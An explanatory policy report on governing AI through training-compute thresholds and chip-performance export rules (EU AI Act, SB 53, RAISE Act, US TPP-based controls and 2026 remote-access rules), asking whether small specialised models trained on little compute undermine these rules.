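# Small specialised AI models and the case for governing AI by computing power and chip generation

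## Compute thresholds, chip generations and the challenge from small models

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, it uses. Its two main forms are laws that attach duties to any AI model trained with more than a stated amount of computing, and laws that restrict who may buy or rent chips above a stated performance. Both rely on the most capable general models also being the ones that take the most computing to train, which has been true for over a decade. Small models built for a single job challenge this pattern, because some of them match far larger models at that job for a tiny fraction of the cost. How far this weakens the case for the rules depends on which jobs small models can match them at, what the cost includes, and what the rules are for.

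### Models, training and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A small language model may have a few billion parameters; the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. In training, the developer's software sets these numbers by feeding the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), comparing its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The first large pass, called pre-training, covers trillions of tokens. Post-training follows, usually with chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which good answers earn a reward. Running the finished model to get answers, called inference, does not change the parameters.

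Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put the training compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model at 2,448 billion FLOP per token, or about six per parameter. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the total. At the same rate, a model with 7 billion parameters requires 42 billion FLOP per token, so post-training it on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, roughly 240,000 times higher.

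FLOP per second measures a chip's speed rather than the total computation it performs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A slow car can cover a long distance given enough time, and much of the argument below depends on the same being true of slow chips.

Models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss (the size of its prediction errors on text outside its training data) to its training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data. Loss falls smoothly as all three grow together, but practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to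 zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady progress. They may be right about the mathematics, but all-or-nothing scoring is often the measure that matters, since a sum is either correct or incorrect. Developers acted on the link between compute and capability, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

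The pattern has limits that its defenders acknowledge. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute. Post-training can greatly improve a model with little extra compute. Many methods match the gain from a fivefold increase in training compute, and some match the gain from more than a twentyfold increase. Developers can also use more compute when the model answers, called test-time compute, by letting it reason at length or make many attempts and keep the best. Training compute is therefore a decent guide to capability when comparing general models built by similar methods at about the same time. It is a worse guide for models built years apart, and worse still when all of one model's post-training was aimed at a single task.

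### Five chips

Developers train large models on specialised chips. The five discussed most often in this debate are all NVIDIA designs from three generations, or families of chips released together. A chip's peak 16-bit speed is the most operations it can perform per second on numbers sixteen binary digits long, a common format for training.

| Chip | Generation | Released | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) |
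|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 2020 | 312 | 600 |
| H100 | Hopper | 2022 | 989 | 900 |
| H800 | Hopper | 2023 | about 990 | 400 |
| H200 | Hopper | 2024 | 989 | 900 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,800 |

The release years and the H800's speed come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI hardware. The A100's figures come from the data sheet of NVIDIA (2021). For the newer chips, NVIDIA's headline numbers are twice as high as those in the table: NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979, and NVIDIA lists a set of eight B200s at 36,000. Those numbers assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros that lie in a fixed pattern, and a footnote to NVIDIA's H100 data sheet halves them for ordinary work. Anyone who sets the A100's plain 312 against the H100's 1,979 will find a sixfold jump where the like-for-like ratio is 3.2. (At the H100's launch NVIDIA (2022) did advertise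 six times the throughput, but it got there by switching to 8-bit numbers, which accounts for half of the gain.)

The three Hopper chips, the H100, H200 and H800, do 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed. The H200 differs from the H100 in memory, with 141 gigabytes against 80 and 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. US rules had stopped NVIDIA from selling its two most advanced chips in China, so it modified the H100 into a version it could legally export there, the H800 (Nellis and Lee, 2023, *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, Reuters). NVIDIA mainly cut the speed of the links between chips, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

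Links between chips matter most for large models. At two bytes per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte chips can hold, so it must be split across chips that constantly exchange data. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. Training it requires several times more memory than that, but still fits easily on a single server.

None of the five chips is NVIDIA's newest. By January 2026, the H100 had fallen to less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The A100 is three generations behind Rubin, which performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and is now ramping up to full production.

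### Why regulators chose computing power

Governments have few ways to control AI, because data and trained models are easy to copy and algorithms spread through papers and conversation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the standard case that hardware is easier to control. A large training run often needs thousands of chips in one data centre and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a state can withhold them. Computing operations are easy to count and report. A small number of firms also control key steps in making the chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the dominant manufacturers of advanced logic chips as of 2023. Export restrictions also cover the ASML lithography machines needed to make those chips.

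Pistillo and colleagues add more legal reasons for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, so it knows which duties it will owe, and a regulator can verify the figure afterwards. Because training at the frontier costs millions of dollars, a high threshold also exempts universities, small companies and individual researchers. They rightly count this as a merit, but the challenge from small models arises because the same exemption covers anyone building something harmful on a small budget.

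Two of compute's supposed properties hold only partly. Compute is countable in principle, but Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. It is also detectable only in large amounts. By Epoch AI's count, the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026. Someone training on eight H100s uses about one part in two million of that, and no power meter or satellite image would pick them out.

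### Lines on models and lines on chips

The term "compute threshold" can refer to a threshold for the computation used to train a model or for the performance of a chip. The AI Act is the leading example of the first kind. A developer whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must evaluate it, assess its risks and report serious incidents, whichever chips were used. The US export controls are the leading example of the second kind. They require sellers to get a licence before sending certain chips to certain destinations, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. A developer in Paris who trains an enormous model therefore has to comply with the AI Act but is not restricted by the export controls. Those controls would apply to the sale of even one top chip to a buyer in a restricted country who wanted it for weather forecasting, which the AI Act does not cover.

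Chip rules also differ from rules on models in their aims, since chip rules try to keep computing capacity out of some hands, while rules on models try to identify the few models that need close scrutiny. Most advocates of rules on models claim no more for them than that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because compute is a rough guide to capability, which is itself a rough guide to risk. The paper still recommends compute as an initial filter for further scrutiny because it is relatively easy to measure, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives it the same function. A filter can be useful even if it misses some risky models, so the dispute is about how many it misses and how dangerous they are.

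### The challenge in premises

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. A small specialised model has at most a few tens of billions of parameters and is trained for one task or family of tasks.

1. On some narrow tasks, small specialised models do as well as the frontier models of the same date.
2. Training such a model takes little compute, and older chips are good enough for it.
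3. Some of those tasks are dangerous.
4. So rules that draw their lines by training compute or by chip performance miss some of what they are meant to catch.

Test scores and the recipes that produced them are both relevant to premise 1. However, a small model that matches a large one on benchmark questions may not match it on the work those questions are meant to represent.

The FLOP counts of actual training runs test Premise 2 directly, but it is harder to decide which compute to count. Hardly any developers of small specialised models start from scratch. They take an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and often train it by distillation, that is, on the outputs of a stronger model called the teacher. Both the open-weight model and the teacher's outputs carry inherited compute, which someone else used earlier. If most of the small model's ability came from a teacher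 that crossed the legal threshold, the rule could already have been applied to the teacher, and the small model looks more like a case of capability spreading from the frontier than a way around the rule. Evidence on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls is also relevant, since it indicates how long models trained with little compute will remain limited to narrow skills.

Much of the argument depends on the word "those" in premise 3, because the tasks on which small models match frontier models must overlap with the dangerous ones. Only evidence from the dangerous fields can show that they do. Equalling a frontier model at competition mathematics is not evidence that a small model can do the same with pathogens or break-ins to computer networks. Defenders of thresholds granted early on that there is some overlap. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites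 MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours once its users had it search for poisons, and accepts that in some domains training may take so little compute that a threshold is no practical restriction. But MegaSyn matched no frontier language model at anything. It shows that premise 3 can be true of small models independently of premise 1, which if anything makes the problem older than the recent results suggest.

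The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the rules were meant to catch narrow, cheap, dangerous models. If a threshold exists to flag general models whose abilities nobody can predict, a chemistry model that falls below it reveals a gap in the law, not a failure of the threshold. But the threshold has failed if lawmakers offered it as protection against AI-assisted weapons in general. The evidence of its purpose is in the texts of the rules and the proposals for changing them.

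### Little compute and older chips

Premise 2 links using little compute with using older chips, but a developer can easily do one without the other. Compute here means the total number of operations, while the chip's generation affects how fast they run. At peak speed, the post-training run described earlier, which puts a billion tokens through a 7-billion-parameter model, would take an hour and a half on eight H100s and under five hours on eight A100s. Real runs reach only part of peak speed, so both would take two to three times as long. For a job this size, using the older chips means waiting overnight instead of for an afternoon.

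A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 320 years at peak speed and one A100 about a thousand, so feasibility depends largely on how many chips a developer can gather and how well they work together. At peak speed, 2,048 H100s would finish the run in 57 days and 2,048 A100s in six months. Older chips make a frontier run slower, use more electricity and cause more problems with the links between chips, but the arithmetic alone does not rule it out.

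A separate claim, often made alongside the challenge from small models, is that large clusters of older or weaker chips can train frontier models. This claim needs its own evidence. DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 2,048 H800s and describe its performance as state of the art. With 671 billion parameters, it does not support the case for small models. It also doesn't fit the claim about older chips well, because the H800 belonged to the newest generation on sale when that chip was released. The H800 does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as an H100, and only its links between chips were slower.

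Another difference is that the cluster claim, if true, weakens the case for chip rules but not the case for rules on models. A frontier model trained on A100s would use about as many FLOP as one trained on B200s, so it would cross the same training-compute threshold. Small specialised models are a problem for both kinds of rule, because they stay far below any threshold set for frontier models and need so few chips that almost anyone can get enough. Chip counts, network speeds and power bills from large clusters can show whether the cluster claim is true, but they don't test premises 1 to 3.

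## How rules that sort chips by performance draw the line

US export rules give every chip a score based on its peak speed and set limits on that score, rather than banning Hopper or Blackwell chips by name. Each NVIDIA generation has been much faster than the one before, so a limit on the score usually falls between two generations. The limit also applies to chips from other makers and to chips not yet designed.

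### Total processing performance

The score is total processing performance (TPP). Its current form dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nearly all the arithmetic in training consists of these operations. The factor of 2 is there because each one counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets already count both, so one can multiply the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. That gives 312 × 16 = 4,992 for the A100, 989 × 16 = 15,824 for the H100, and 2,250 × 16 =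 36,000 for the B200.

Chips usually run twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits, and multiplying speed by bit length cancels this out. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to the data sheet figure cited in *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. If formats give different products, the highest counts. The calculation must use the speed for ordinary arithmetic, without the sparsity mode that doubles NVIDIA's headline figures.

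| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Most chips within 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 gigabytes) | 4,992 | 2,039 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 758 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 333 |

The H100 and H200 have the same total processing performance (TPP) because the formula leaves out memory. The formula also leaves out the links between chips, so the H800 scores practically the same as both. The memory figures come from NVIDIA's data sheets.

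### The lines in category 3A090

Category 3A090 of the US control list covers advanced AI chips. A chip falls into its stricter part, 3A090.a, at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The A100 exceeds that threshold by 4 per cent, while its predecessor, the 2017 V100, has a TPP of 2,000. Among NVIDIA's main data-centre chips, the threshold separates one generation from the next about as well as a list of chip names would.

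Under the first version of the rule, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP reached 4,800 and its links ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more, the A100's speed. NVIDIA therefore cut the H800's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and did not reduce its computing performance. The 2023 rule dropped the condition on links, so the H800, whose TPP was more than three times the threshold, came under control.

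In its place the Bureau added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only area made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without it, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into weaker ones and sell them together. So 3A090.a also covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. If it were split into four, each chip would have a TPP of 3,956, under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence. A manufacturer would have to split it into ten to get each chip below 1,600, and the buyer would then have to link ten chips together instead of using one.

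A milder part, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Neither part covers chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes most gaming cards. These thresholds still apply, because the newest rule on AI chips, from November 2026, did not change the technical parameters, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes.

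### January 2026: a way through for the H200

Exporting a chip covered by 3A090 to China requires a licence, and until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that on 15 January for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips still need a licence, but the Bureau now judges each application on its merits.

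The rule gives two examples of chips that qualify, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of a little over 20,900, so the Bureau seems to have set the limit just above it. The B200 exceeds both limits. If the Bureau had counted the speedup from sparsity, the H200 would have had a TPP of nearly 32,000 and failed too.

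The rules also limit memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. A chip with a modest TPP and very fast memory could therefore be excellent for running models. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a parallel rise in US tariffs on semiconductors used the same performance thresholds.

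Meeting the two limits only gets an application considered. The exporter must also certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders as a result, and that the chips for China will not take up factory capacity needed for equal or better chips for American users. The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. As a side effect, which the Bureau may well have intended, this cap rules out any chip made only for China, as the H800 was, because such a chip has no American sales.

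The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons purposes, describe how the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely, and list the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country. The lab checks the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, and link speed.

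The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chinese companies that want chips for their own data centres elsewhere still face the presumption of denial. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the Bureau returned the applications without action. The January rule has not led to steady sales in China either. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that NVIDIA has stopped selling licensed H200s there.

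### November 2026: adding up the chips

Each of these limits applies to one chip at a time and to the place or company that receives it. A company in Shanghai could still rent time on someone else's H100s or B200s in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop that.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that 3A090 chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the chips they can use. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

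Several provisions broaden the rule. An exporter cannot avoid "knowledge" by not asking, because the Bureau presumes it if the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The rule also covers computing supplied for a listed company, so it applies when a customer in a third country trains a model on a Chinese firm's behalf. It still applies after the chips are delivered, so a data centre that bought chips for local customers can need a licence to switch them to a Chinese customer, even though the chips have not moved, as the National Law Review (2026) notes.

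Operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips across buildings, because the rule adds up chips across "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to work as a single pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating their computing for listed customers from the rest, and suggests that companies consider sending the Bureau comments on the threshold and how chips are counted. Sites that share no network seem to count separately. If so, a company could rent 700 H100s at each of four unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model across them but could easily train four small ones.

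The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States for now, because putting chips in them involves no export. Foreign data centres that already served listed companies above the line have 90 days to get a licence, and the Bureau reviews applications case by case.

The rule's legal basis is less secure than its wording suggests. Earlier official guidance treated providing computing capacity as a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that guidance. It adds that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it the power to regulate remote access. A court might take that support as a sign that the Bureau did not already have this power.

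### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

The November threshold is based on total performance, regardless of chip generation. A data centre reaches it with 334 B200s, 759 H100s or 2,404 A100s, and has the same duty in each case. Only chips too weak to fall under 3A090, such as the V100, can be exported in any quantity without a licence.

Dividing the 12,000,000 TPP line by the bit length gives the computing speed it allows. At 16 bits, that is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 per cent of their peak, a fair figure for a well-run large job, the speed falls to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A customer using all the chips the line allows could then perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about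 13 months, and reaching 10^26 would take more than ten years.

These figures assume that the customer never adds chips and that all the chips work on one run without a break, using 16-bit numbers throughout. Chips that do the whole run at 8 bits work twice as fast for the same TPP, and if they still reached 40 per cent of peak, 10^25 FLOP would take a little over six months. At 16 bits and 30 per cent of peak, the run would last about 17 months. None of this changes the order of magnitude. Given enough time, a company that stays under the line can train a model that would have been near the frontier a few years ago, because the rule limits how fast a customer can compute but not the total.

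Small specialised models need far less computing power than a cluster at the line provides. In theory, such a cluster would finish the 7-billion-parameter post-training run described earlier in less than two and a half minutes, though so small a job can't be spread efficiently over so many chips. Eight H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1 per cent of the line, and eight A100s have a third of that. A cluster of 760 H100s is about 95 times what the small developer needs, though ChinaTalk's description of it as "a very small cluster" is right for a company training frontier models.

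Shipping a single H100 to Shanghai requires a licence. But a company in Shanghai can rent eight of them in a large data centre in Japan, and the November rule requires no licence from anyone as long as all such customers there together stay below the line. The Bureau spelled out an exception in November, as its reading of an older rule. Holland & Knight report that if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing, the Bureau considers the chips to have always been "for" that company, so they needed a licence whatever the total. This exception doesn't apply to a customer renting eight chips out of thousands.

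Whether this counts as a gap depends on what the rules are for. The January rule is meant, among other things, to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The November rule is meant to keep companies from listed countries from training advanced models on American chips. Both aims concern computing on a national or industrial scale, and eight rented H100s make no difference to either. But the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November rule partly by the risk that advanced models could help with, for example, weapons of mass destruction or cyber-espionage. If small models can also give real help with any of these, the rule leaves part of that risk unaddressed.

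### What the score leaves out

Gupta and colleagues object to performance thresholds altogether. They write that the thresholds are "blind to the intended downstream use" of the models people train on the chips, and that better training software lets developers get around a limit on TPP by doing more with weaker hardware. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model the Chinese company Tencent trained on the H20, a chip NVIDIA could sell in China without a licence at the time.

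The objection about use is plainly right. An H100 has the same TPP whether it forecasts rain, ranks videos or designs a toxin, so no TPP threshold can separate these uses. The objection about software concerns how much can be done with a given TPP. It suggests that a fixed threshold restricts less each year, which would be as much a reason to lower the threshold as to abandon it.

Another weakness of TPP is that it measures peak arithmetic, and some work hardly depends on that. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, compares real running times on the V100 and the A100, which has 2.5 times the V100's TPP. It reports that the A100 trained BERT, an early language model, 2.1 times as fast as the V100, but a recommendation model only 1.2 times as fast. On the A100, heavy arithmetic took up 73 per cent of BERT's running time and 14 per cent of the recommendation model's. TPP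 is therefore a reasonable guide to a chip's value for language models, the rules' main concern, but a poor guide for some other kinds of AI.

The same article models a chip design that beats both the A100 and the H100 on deep-learning work, although it uses 12-nanometre manufacturing, a process older than the ones NVIDIA used for either. Nobody has built the chip. If somebody did, it would embarrass controls that restrict manufacturing processes more than it would embarrass a score like TPP, which goes by the speed of the finished chip and takes no interest in how small its transistors are. (A factory in China selling to Chinese buyers is another matter, since American export rules mostly cannot reach the sale.)

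The best reply to Gupta and colleagues is that officials can check a chip's performance before it crosses the border. Under the January rule, a lab tests a sample from the batch and compares the result with the application. No lab can test what a buyer will do with a chip next year. Performance is a crude measure, but lawmakers may only be able to replace it with a precise one that they have to take on trust.

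The November rule takes the use of chips on trust in one exemption. It exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users, provided the parties file a report. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance's business is ranking videos, but it also develops language models, and the same chips can do either job. The export-control analyst Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption would open an enormous loophole. A rule that relied more on use, as the critics want, would have this problem throughout.

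A lab can confirm the TPP of one chip, but the November line concerns how much TPP a data centre gives to particular customers, which depends on contracts, network settings and who owns whom. Border inspections can't reveal this, so officials have to rely on the data centre's checks on its customers, and these have failed before. US authorities are conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips, over suspected diversion to China.

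### The defence bill

Congress may soon write part of this into law. Eastland reports that its leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. The version the House passed earlier had no comparable limits on chips.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop NVIDIA and its competitors from selling chips as powerful as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Export licences for such chips are already presumed to be denied, but the Bureau can drop that presumption with a new rule, as it did for the H200, and a statute would remove that option. The bill also contains provisions against remote access, which might settle the doubt about the Bureau's powers. As introduced, it would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days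 before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence during that time by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips after they are sent abroad. NVIDIA and other companies had argued that this was untested and might not be feasible, but NVIDIA has now said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its own tracking software. The Match Act would further restrict sales of the machines that make chips. None of the three bills was law by 5 December, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

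## How rules that count training compute decide which models are covered

Rules on models count the operations used in training, rather than regulating chips. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act all do this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go much further than the three laws.

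| Instrument | Line (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| SB 53 and RAISE | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, and more if revenue exceeds $500 million |
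| Draft treaty, monitored training | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, post-training | 10^23 | Prohibition |
| Draft treaty, all training | 10^24 | Prohibition |

The lowest line in the table is about 240 times higher than the total for the billion-token post-training run described earlier.

### The European Union's two lines

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody can list all the tasks that would qualify, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a stand-in. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute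 to train, but some larger models take less and some smaller ones take more. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

A broadly capable model counts as general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. A model trained only to transcribe speech does not, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. These rules therefore don't cover a small specialised model that can do only one thing, however much compute went into it. (The Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, depend on what a system does, not on compute.) Many small language models keep some general ability after specialised training, though, so their status is less clear than a chess program's.

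The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed this threshold or will pass it, which may be before training starts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation duties, but not if the model is classed as posing systemic risk.

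A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The European Commission reads "most advanced" as a moving standard, so the provider of a model that barely passes 10^25 FLOP has a better case now than it would have had in 2024.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first substantive amendment to the Act, which entered into force a week earlier, postponed many duties on high-risk systems but not those on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*).

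The 10^25 threshold has not moved, although the Act obliges the Commission to adjust it when technology requires. France and Germany pushed to raise it to spare local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside (summarised in LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would relieve the makers of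 mid-sized general models but still leave small specialised ones below it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general model, that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That is ten times the EU's upper threshold. New York's legislature first passed a different law, but amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

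A company that crosses the compute threshold becomes a frontier developer. Before it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the deadline in both states is 24 hours.

The larger duties apply only to frontier developers that, counting their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models to the state. In New York they must also file a statement of who owns them. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million in either state, and New York can impose up to $3 million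 for later ones.

New York's original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit. Amendments removed both provisions. The two states now mainly require disclosure, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations avoids a good deal of paperwork and public attention, but models above that threshold don't have to pass a test either.

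The revenue test spares companies that might struggle with the cost of compliance, and does not measure danger. A developer with little revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have only the smaller set of duties.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill with the same threshold, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme before release. Congress has not passed it. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, which could affect SB 53 and RAISE.

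### Which computing counts

The Commission lets providers estimate a model's training compute in either of two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed reached, or they can count six FLOP per parameter per token. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30 per cent. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, whereas the TPP score in the export rules gives an 8-bit operation half the weight.

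For the 10^25 line, developers generally have to count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer starts from existing parameters, the computing that produced them counts too. So does the computing used to generate synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, even if it discards some of that data, so a developer that generates a hundred answers and trains on the best ten has to count the computing for all hundred.

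The Commission does not count the computing used to generate publicly available synthetic data, or the computing used for safety tests and failed experiments. It also does not count the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Most importantly for small models, it excludes the computing used to train the teacher model in distillation.

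Suppose the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, writes a billion tokens of worked solutions, and a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter student on them. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so writing the solutions takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, about twenty times the compute used to train the student on them. The developer has to count this compute towards the student's total unless it publishes the data. Training the teacher took more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's upper threshold, but none of that counts towards the student's total, whether or not the data is published. A developer who buys outputs from a closed model may not know how large the model is, and would then have to guess how much compute was used to generate them.

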